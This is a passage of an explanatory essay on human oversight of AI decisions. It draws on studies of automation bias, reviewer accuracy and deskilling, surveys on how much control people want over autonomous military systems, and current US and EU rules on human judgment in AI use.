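The best field evidence that selective review can work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening or screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan for risk from 1 to 10, and only scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers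 and normal screening found 73.8%, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the gain didn't come only from sending the right scans to a second reader. Because at least one radiologist read every scan, the trial doesn't show that low-risk scans can safely go without human review.

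### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers *c* because it leads supervisors to accept wrong output. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, raises *f*. The same supervisor can show both. The 46 physicians missed two-thirds of the AI's errors and rejected a tenth of its correct answers.

Whether training helps is especially important for weapons. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

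Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. Using a model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but this made almost no difference to the public.

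Kahn and colleagues report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But these rates seem to include people who had no reason to change their answer. They are calculated from 1,592 and 516 rounds, about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (for the cadets, 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524), and the advice should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. If all those rounds were included, someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, barely better than guessing, so the two groups could have very different levels of aversion despite their similar rates.

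Training may not explain the cadets' lower automation bias either. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT made people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy. Everyone in the experiment formed an opinion before seeing the advice, whereas a supervisor often sees the machine's answer first.

Wrongly overriding an automated system can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

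NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety board, describes how a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The car had referred a doubtful case to a person, as selective review requires, and the person got it wrong. Waymo had also recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles a month earlier, during an investigation of similar incidents, so the case doesn't show that the cars would do better without assistants. To find that out, investigators would need to know how often the assistants were right.

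### Attention, time pressure and loss of skill

A reviewer's *c* and *f* can change within an afternoon. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short programs. Some programs contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and under 6 minutes on the others.

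Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Asking supervisors whether they are checking carefully enough therefore can't replace measuring what they catch.

Seeing the agent fail did not make participants better at catching hidden defects overall. They caught 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. There may have been a brief benefit. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

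If seeing a machine fail makes supervisors more alert only briefly or not at all, supervisors of a reliable machine can't count on its rare failures to keep them alert. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review of experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The human reviewer's *c* may therefore fall along with the machine's *e*. If *e* falls from 2% to 0.5% and *c* from 60% to 40%, the largest *f* at which review still helps drops from 1.2% to 0.2%.

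The programming study showed no clear sign of fatigue. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, so practice and feedback seem to have outweighed any tiredness. The same may not be true for an operator who watches sonar images all night, so a test of oversight should last as long as a real shift.

Time pressure can make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%, with or without a time limit. But with a time limit, they relied more on the AI and their errors were larger. The AI still improved their estimates overall and offset some of the harm time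 pressure did when they worked alone.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step in 84% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Junior residents' accuracy fell sharply with wrong estimates, while senior residents' stayed about the same.

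But experience comes from doing the task, and supervisors may stop doing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

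A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily produce. The margin of error rules out a decline as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one. In both studies, the doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves. Neither study shows what happens to the skill of someone who only approves a machine's decisions and so gets much less practice.

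### What an error rate does not measure

There can be good reasons to keep a human reviewer even if they add more errors than they remove. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the purpose of oversight as reducing risk, which includes unfair or degrading treatment as well as wrong outputs. For example, a program can predict loan defaults accurately and still use information that a bank should not use. Comparing its predictions with actual defaults won't reveal this problem, so somebody has to judge whether the information should be used.

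Oversight can also make someone responsible for what a system does, which is one reason people give for wanting human control. This works only if that person can change the outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. An operator who has two seconds to approve each strike will catch almost no errors and may still take the blame. A low *c* may therefore indicate a problem with accountability as well as accuracy.

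Another reason is contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it. A rejected job applicant may know that the software confused them with someone else, but a reviewer looking at the same file could not. Appeals can therefore correct errors that routine review misses. Few people appeal against a decision in their favour, however, so appeals mostly correct errors that harm the person affected. The overall error rate does not show whether a wronged person got a hearing or had any remedy.

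The strongest practical argument concerns new kinds of failure. A measured error rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Conditions can change, and software may have to classify objects unlike any in its training or be deliberately manipulated. It may then make errors with high confidence, which a reviewer who sees only its least confident decisions will never see. Random checks of confident decisions can find these errors, but many checks are needed. If a new type of mine causes errors in 1 of every 500 confident decisions and a reviewer notices 60% of such errors, it takes about 2,500 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

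Such checks can take place after the system has acted. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or change a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many decisions and retrain or redesign the system. A person who reviews past decisions can discover a new failure without overriding any correct decisions, but can't undo a strike that has already happened.

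## Designing oversight for a public that disagrees

When survey respondents disagree, a designer can arrive at a single system in five steps: set a minimum for reliability, set a minimum for human control, decide which actions need a person's approval, choose what to record and who can appeal, and test the design again with the people it affects. Each step leaves some group dissatisfied. The two minimums come first because they protect people whom a majority might ignore. The designer can then use the survey to help decide how to spend the remaining money.

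### Two minimums before any vote

Most Australians who opposed autonomous targeting said they would accept it if the technology did better than humans. A natural minimum for a mine-clearing submarine is therefore the performance of the crew it would replace. Missions completed, mines found and false alarms should be measured separately, so that using extra batteries to complete more missions can't make up for finding fewer mines.

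The submarine in the Australian survey detonates a suspected mine by itself when its software estimates a 99% probability that the object is a mine, but that estimate could be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such objects are mines, testers need to check 299 in a row and find no mistakes, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This testing leaves dissatisfied both the 8% of Australians who opposed autonomous targeting however well it worked and anyone who wanted the submarine sooner or cheaper.

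A reasonable minimum for human control is that someone can recall the submarine and that it works only in an area and for a period that a commander has set. The American forecasting experiment found that even a little control can satisfy many people. It may satisfy them less when a naval officer holds that control. The people most likely to object are among the 31% of Australians who left the submarine fully autonomous. Recalling the submarine requires a communication link, and some of them would rather spend that money on batteries.

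If meeting the two minimums together costs more than the budget, the navy can't afford an acceptable submarine and shouldn't build one. The Australian survey didn't offer participants the option of not building, so a new survey should.

### Which actions need approval

Human approval matters most for actions that nobody can reverse, such as a detonation. A fruitless search only wastes time, and an analyst can correct a wrong label on a sonar image. The nine-country survey supports basing approval requirements on the stakes, since removing the human lowered ratings much more for lethal uses of AI than for other uses.

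The stakes also vary by place, since a wrong detonation may damage only the submarine in empty water but could kill divers if they are nearby. Because the 99% threshold is a software setting, a commander could require permission for every detonation near people and only for doubtful objects elsewhere. This would satisfy neither the 31% who wanted no permission requests nor the 7% who wanted one every time.

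The designer also has to decide what the system should do when no human answers. War on the Rocks notes that the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A submarine that finds a mine and gets no reply could mark the mine's position and move on, so that ships can avoid it. A bomb-dropping drone could hold its fire. For a ship under missile attack, waiting might be the worst choice, so one rule for lost contact can't serve every system.

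Better sensors may shrink the disagreement. Suppose the submarine is unsure about 100 of every 1,000 mines and new sensors reduce that to 40. It would interrupt its work less often, which should please people who care about endurance, and a person would still decide every doubtful case. The navy has to measure whether that person's decisions reduce errors, since this depends on the operator.

### Median, average or strongest objection

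On the Australian control slider, 31% of respondents chose full autonomy, 61% chose to have the system ask permission when its certainty was below 99%, 6% chose to have it ask every time, and 1% added hourly monitoring. The median respondent chose permission below 99% certainty.

This median choice would beat each of the others in a two-way vote if people prefer options nearer to their own. It would beat full autonomy by 68% to 31%, because everyone who wanted still more control would support it, and it would beat constant permission by 92% to 7%. Some people might prefer either extreme to the compromise, for example because they think an operator who sees only the hardest cases will take the blame for the machine's failures. But 61% chose the compromise, so it would win here even if everyone else voted against it.

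The tight budget is a bigger worry, since some people may have chosen little control only because they had spent their money elsewhere. Even so, 92 of every 100 people chose the first two positions, and the median would rise to constant permission only if about 43 of those 92 really wanted at least that much control.

To follow the average, designers must assign a number to each position, and the result depends on the numbers they choose. Suppose again that the submarine is unsure about 100 of every 1,000 mines. The first position then means no requests for permission, the second means 100, and the last two mean 1,000. The average is about 132 requests, and the 7% of participants who want constant permission account for more than half of that. The median is 100, however extreme the wishes of that 7%. This makes the median harder to manipulate, since they gain nothing by exaggerating.

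Unlike a median, an average can reflect how strongly people feel. The table assumes, for illustration, that each step of too little control bothers people twice as much as each step of too much.

| Design | Average dissatisfaction | Dissatisfaction of the group that objects most |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 1.5 | 6 |
| Permission below 99% certainty | 0.5 | 4 |
| Permission every time | 1.3 | 2 |
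| Permission and hourly monitoring | 2.2 | 3 |

Both the average and the median support permission below 99%. A designer who wants to spare the group that objects most would require permission every time, although 92% of participants chose less control than that. Moving from permission below 99% to permission every time would take those 92% a step further from their choice and bring 7% a step closer. The average would therefore support the move only if people who want more control minded each missing step about 13 times as much as others minded each extra one.

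Giving priority to the strongest objection makes sense when the objectors face a serious harm that others don't, but less sense when they simply hold a strong opinion. The rule also rewards people for overstating their feelings. If some objectors oppose the weapon's existence, the rule leads to no weapon.

The drone is a harder case because its features have no natural order from less to more. No feature attracted more than 40% of participants, so if each one needed a majority, the drone would have none, even though the average participant bought about two.

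Votes between whole designs can also go in circles. Suppose three equal groups rank an operator, batteries and video recording as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Operator | Batteries | Video |
| Group B | Batteries | Video | Operator |
| Group C | Video | Operator | Batteries |

Two-thirds prefer the operator to batteries, two-thirds prefer batteries to video, and two-thirds prefer video to the operator. Because these preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. A simpler procedure is to buy the most popular features that the budget allows and check who gets none of the features they chose. For the drone, the two most popular features were video recordings and the emergency communication system, but 62% of the group that insisted on an operator had bought neither.

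### Records and appeals

Video recording was the drone feature that divided the three groups least, with between 34% and 42% of each group buying it. Some people hoped it would improve the drone's performance, some wanted to settle disputes about what the drone had hit, and some wanted proof that their own side wasn't committing war crimes. People can therefore agree to record what a drone does even if they disagree about whether to trust it.

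A recording doesn't stop a wrongful strike, so it won't satisfy people who want an operator to prevent one. Most participants in every group also spent their money on other things. If only the military can see the recordings, they do little to help outsiders hold it responsible, so the designer has to decide who may view them.

The submarine could log each sonar image, the software's certainty, the operator's answer and the result, so the navy can measure whether its operators reduce errors. Operators may dislike a log that exposes their mistakes.

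People affected by decisions about jobs or benefits can also appeal. The American job seekers valued appeals highly. But Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) found in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* that telling British participants about a right of appeal made no significant difference to whether they preferred an AI or a public servant, even though they believed the right existed. The job seekers compared systems with and without appeals side by side, whereas each British participant read about only one arrangement, which may have made the appeal less noticeable.

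An agency therefore can't count on appeals to make an AI system popular, although they can still correct errors.

### Whose preferences count

A survey that represents the whole population gives people subject to a system's decisions no more weight than anyone else. Dong and colleagues studied this issue for welfare benefits in three experiments with 3,249 people. In the first, 987 Americans compared a public servant with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest took the other group's perspective, with claimants answering as non-claimants and vice versa.

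On average, the Americans who answered for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In the second experiment, with 1,462 people in Britain, the figure was 5 points. These rates are hard to apply, because "5% more false rejections" could mean that a 30% error rate rises to 35% or to 31.5%. The third experiment removed the ambiguity by stating the resulting error rates.

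Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average there was about 1.2 points below the average for non-claimants but 4.7 points above that for claimants.

Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American experiment and by 4.2 in the British one, where Dong and colleagues paid for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants showed no significant bias. The researchers found no evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits before or knew claimants. Asking officials to imagine themselves as claimants is therefore a poor substitute for asking claimants.

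In the third experiment, Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans choose between pairs of AI programs. Halving the waiting time raised the probability of choosing a program by 0.19 among non-claimants but only 0.11 among claimants, while the two groups gave fairly similar weight to wrongful rejections. This suggests that an agency that followed the non-claimant majority would sacrifice too much accuracy for speed that claimants value less.

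Still, consulting claimants doesn't end the disagreement. When the AI and the public servant performed equally well, British respondents' answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the gap between claimants and non-claimants. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing to accept AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56% of the time.

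The people most affected by the submarine include its operators, divers, and the crews of ships that would cross the cleared water. The navy should show them the measured error rates and delays of a prototype, ask them the trade-off questions again, and report each group's answers separately. If crews reject a design that the wider public prefers, the navy could raise the minimum reliability it requires, but this would disappoint taxpayers who wanted the money spent on something else. The people most affected by the drone are those who live where it would drop bombs, and a survey of Australians is unlikely to reach them.

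### Can one set of AI values serve everyone?

A company can offer several versions of a software assistant, unlike a navy that has to settle on one submarine. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) tested how well a limited number of versions could serve a divided public. They recruited 1,789 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,649.

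In each of ten scenarios, participants chose between two AI responses, each favouring one of five values. In one scenario, a user with little money saved wants help to resign after a bad day at work. The AI can first ask about savings and health insurance, which the study counts as helpfulness, or write the letter without asking, which it counts as autonomy. Autonomy here means the user's freedom to decide, so it resembles human control, but with the user in control rather than a trained operator. Participants answered each scenario twice, with the options reversed the second time, and only consistent choices counted.

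Safety was the top value for 32.6% of participants, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. Any single ranking would therefore have a different top value from that of at least two-thirds of participants. Mitic and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 23 commercial AI models. None put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of participants did.

To compare sets of models, the researchers gave each person and each model a weight for each of five values, with the five weights adding up to 1. They calculated a model's worth to a person by multiplying the person's weight for each value by the model's weight and adding the five products. A person's loss is the difference in worth to them between the best possible model and the best available one.

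| Models on offer | Average loss | Loss of the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 existing models | 0.140 | 0.201 |
| Two, devoted to honesty and autonomy | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Two, devoted to autonomy and equity | 0.102 | 0.152 |
| Three, chosen to help the average person | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| Three, chosen to help the worst-served group | 0.045 | 0.093 |

Whether to serve the average person or the worst-served group matters here, as it did for the submarine. The sets that are best on average leave out equity because few people put it first, though those who do feel strongly about it. Mitic and colleagues prove that when the number of models is small enough, a developer can't give everyone the best available match and also keep the groups' losses about equal.

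The table exaggerates the advantage of models devoted to a single value. A balanced model has a weight of 0.2 on each of the five values, so it is worth 0.2 to everybody. A person with a weight of 0.24 on safety and 0.19 on each of the other values wants something much closer to the balanced model than to one that cares only about safety. Yet by this formula, the safety-only model is worth more to that person, at 0.24. When the researchers measured closeness instead, the best small set was three blended models.

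Participants' priorities also changed with the stakes. They chose autonomy 54% of the time when the stakes were low and 46% when they were high, so a fixed ranking of priorities may not suit even one person in every situation. For assistants, a few versions that all meet the same safety minimum would serve the public better than one. Citizens can't each have their own version of a submarine, but its settings can change with each mission.

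### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight (Article 14) and appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness (Article 15). Neither article sets a numerical threshold or specifies what to do when a human reviewer makes the results less accurate. The Act covers hiring software but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as an autonomous military submarine.

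The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, including systems used in employment, credit and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, reports that the rules for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028.

American policy on autonomous weapons also combines the two demands. Its main document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to a department summary, weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. War on the Rocks notes that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

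Human judgment in this sense doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoided the word "control" in the original 2012 directive because it could imply constant human input. That version required a weapon to stop or request further input if it couldn't complete an attack as its operator intended. Such a weapon resembles the submarine that most Australians chose, which requests input only when it is uncertain.

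Officials don't always describe the policy this way. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". War on the Rocks argues that such language wrongly suggests continuous supervision, and that the judgment that matters comes before anyone deploys the weapon. People who hear "in the loop" probably imagine someone approving each strike, so a survey should describe what the person in the loop does.

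American allies use similarly open wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A navy could probably defend any position on the Australian control slider as appropriate, which leaves the choice to designers and commanders.

The American directive was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update by 3 September and a review every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden years. Designers who follow the directive will need to check which version is in force.

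In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a quick revision could put American troops, allies and partners at risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. Either change would weaken one of the two minimums. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

Oversight also depends on what counts as a weapon. The directive covers systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that these should include the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. Otherwise, a drone might need an operator's permission to strike a target that unsupervised software had chosen.

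International rules on autonomous weapons remain undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of negotiations in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028. Countries did not commit to binding rules, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026. The talks proceed by consensus, so any government can block a decision. This protects whoever objects most, as does a design rule that favours the strongest objection. In Geneva it worked against new limits, because they could not be set without an agreement.

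### The case against letting the public decide

Most people know little about minehunting or medical software, and some of the Australian participants said so themselves. People's answers also seem to depend on the range of error rates in the questionnaire, so the preferences measured in a survey may come partly from the survey itself.

Engineers know more about sonar than the public does, which is a good reason not to ask the public how often an autonomous submarine makes mistakes or whether an operator would catch them. Testers can measure both. It is a weaker reason not to ask the public how much worse it is to kill a diver than to miss a mine, because engineers have no special knowledge of how to weigh one life against another or how much a human decision is worth in money.

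A second objection is that some protections shouldn't depend on popularity. If four-fifths of the public don't claim benefits, a majority can vote for faster benefits decisions whose mistakes harm only the other fifth. A person who loses their income to a software error has a claim to a hearing even if most people would rather save the cost. The laws of war protect civilians in other countries, who have no vote. These rights belong in the minimums, set before anyone measures public preferences.

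Professionals also have duties to the people who rely on them. Suppose tests show that permission requests make the submarine less accurate because tired operators reject real mines. An engineer who adds the requests anyway, because 68% of Australians chose some human control, puts sailors at risk. Many of those Australians wanted control to prevent mistakes, so the engineer wouldn't give them what they wanted either.

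The democratic reply is that a navy acts in its citizens' name and with their money, so they are entitled to a say in which risks it takes. Experts also bring their own values. The Australian survey included video recordings of strikes mainly as an accountability measure, but many participants wanted them for establishing facts or improving the drone. Without the survey, the designers would have misunderstood why people valued the recordings.

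Ignoring the public may also cause practical problems. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that people who lose trust in one government agency's AI also lose trust in other agencies' AI, and they warn that fear of false accusations could keep people from claiming benefits. In their British experiment, the less people wanted the AI to decide, the more they expected to lose trust in a government that used it (correlations of 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for others). But participants answered both questions about the same scenario, one after the other, so the correlations don't show that overriding people's preferences would cause distrust.

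These arguments support using surveys to advise officials whom voters can remove. Unlike a survey, a legislature can question experts, hear from foreign civilians and answer for the result. If a navy rejects the design that 61% of participants chose, it can publish the test results behind that decision, so that voters can judge whether it corrected the participants' factual mistake or replaced the public's values with its own.
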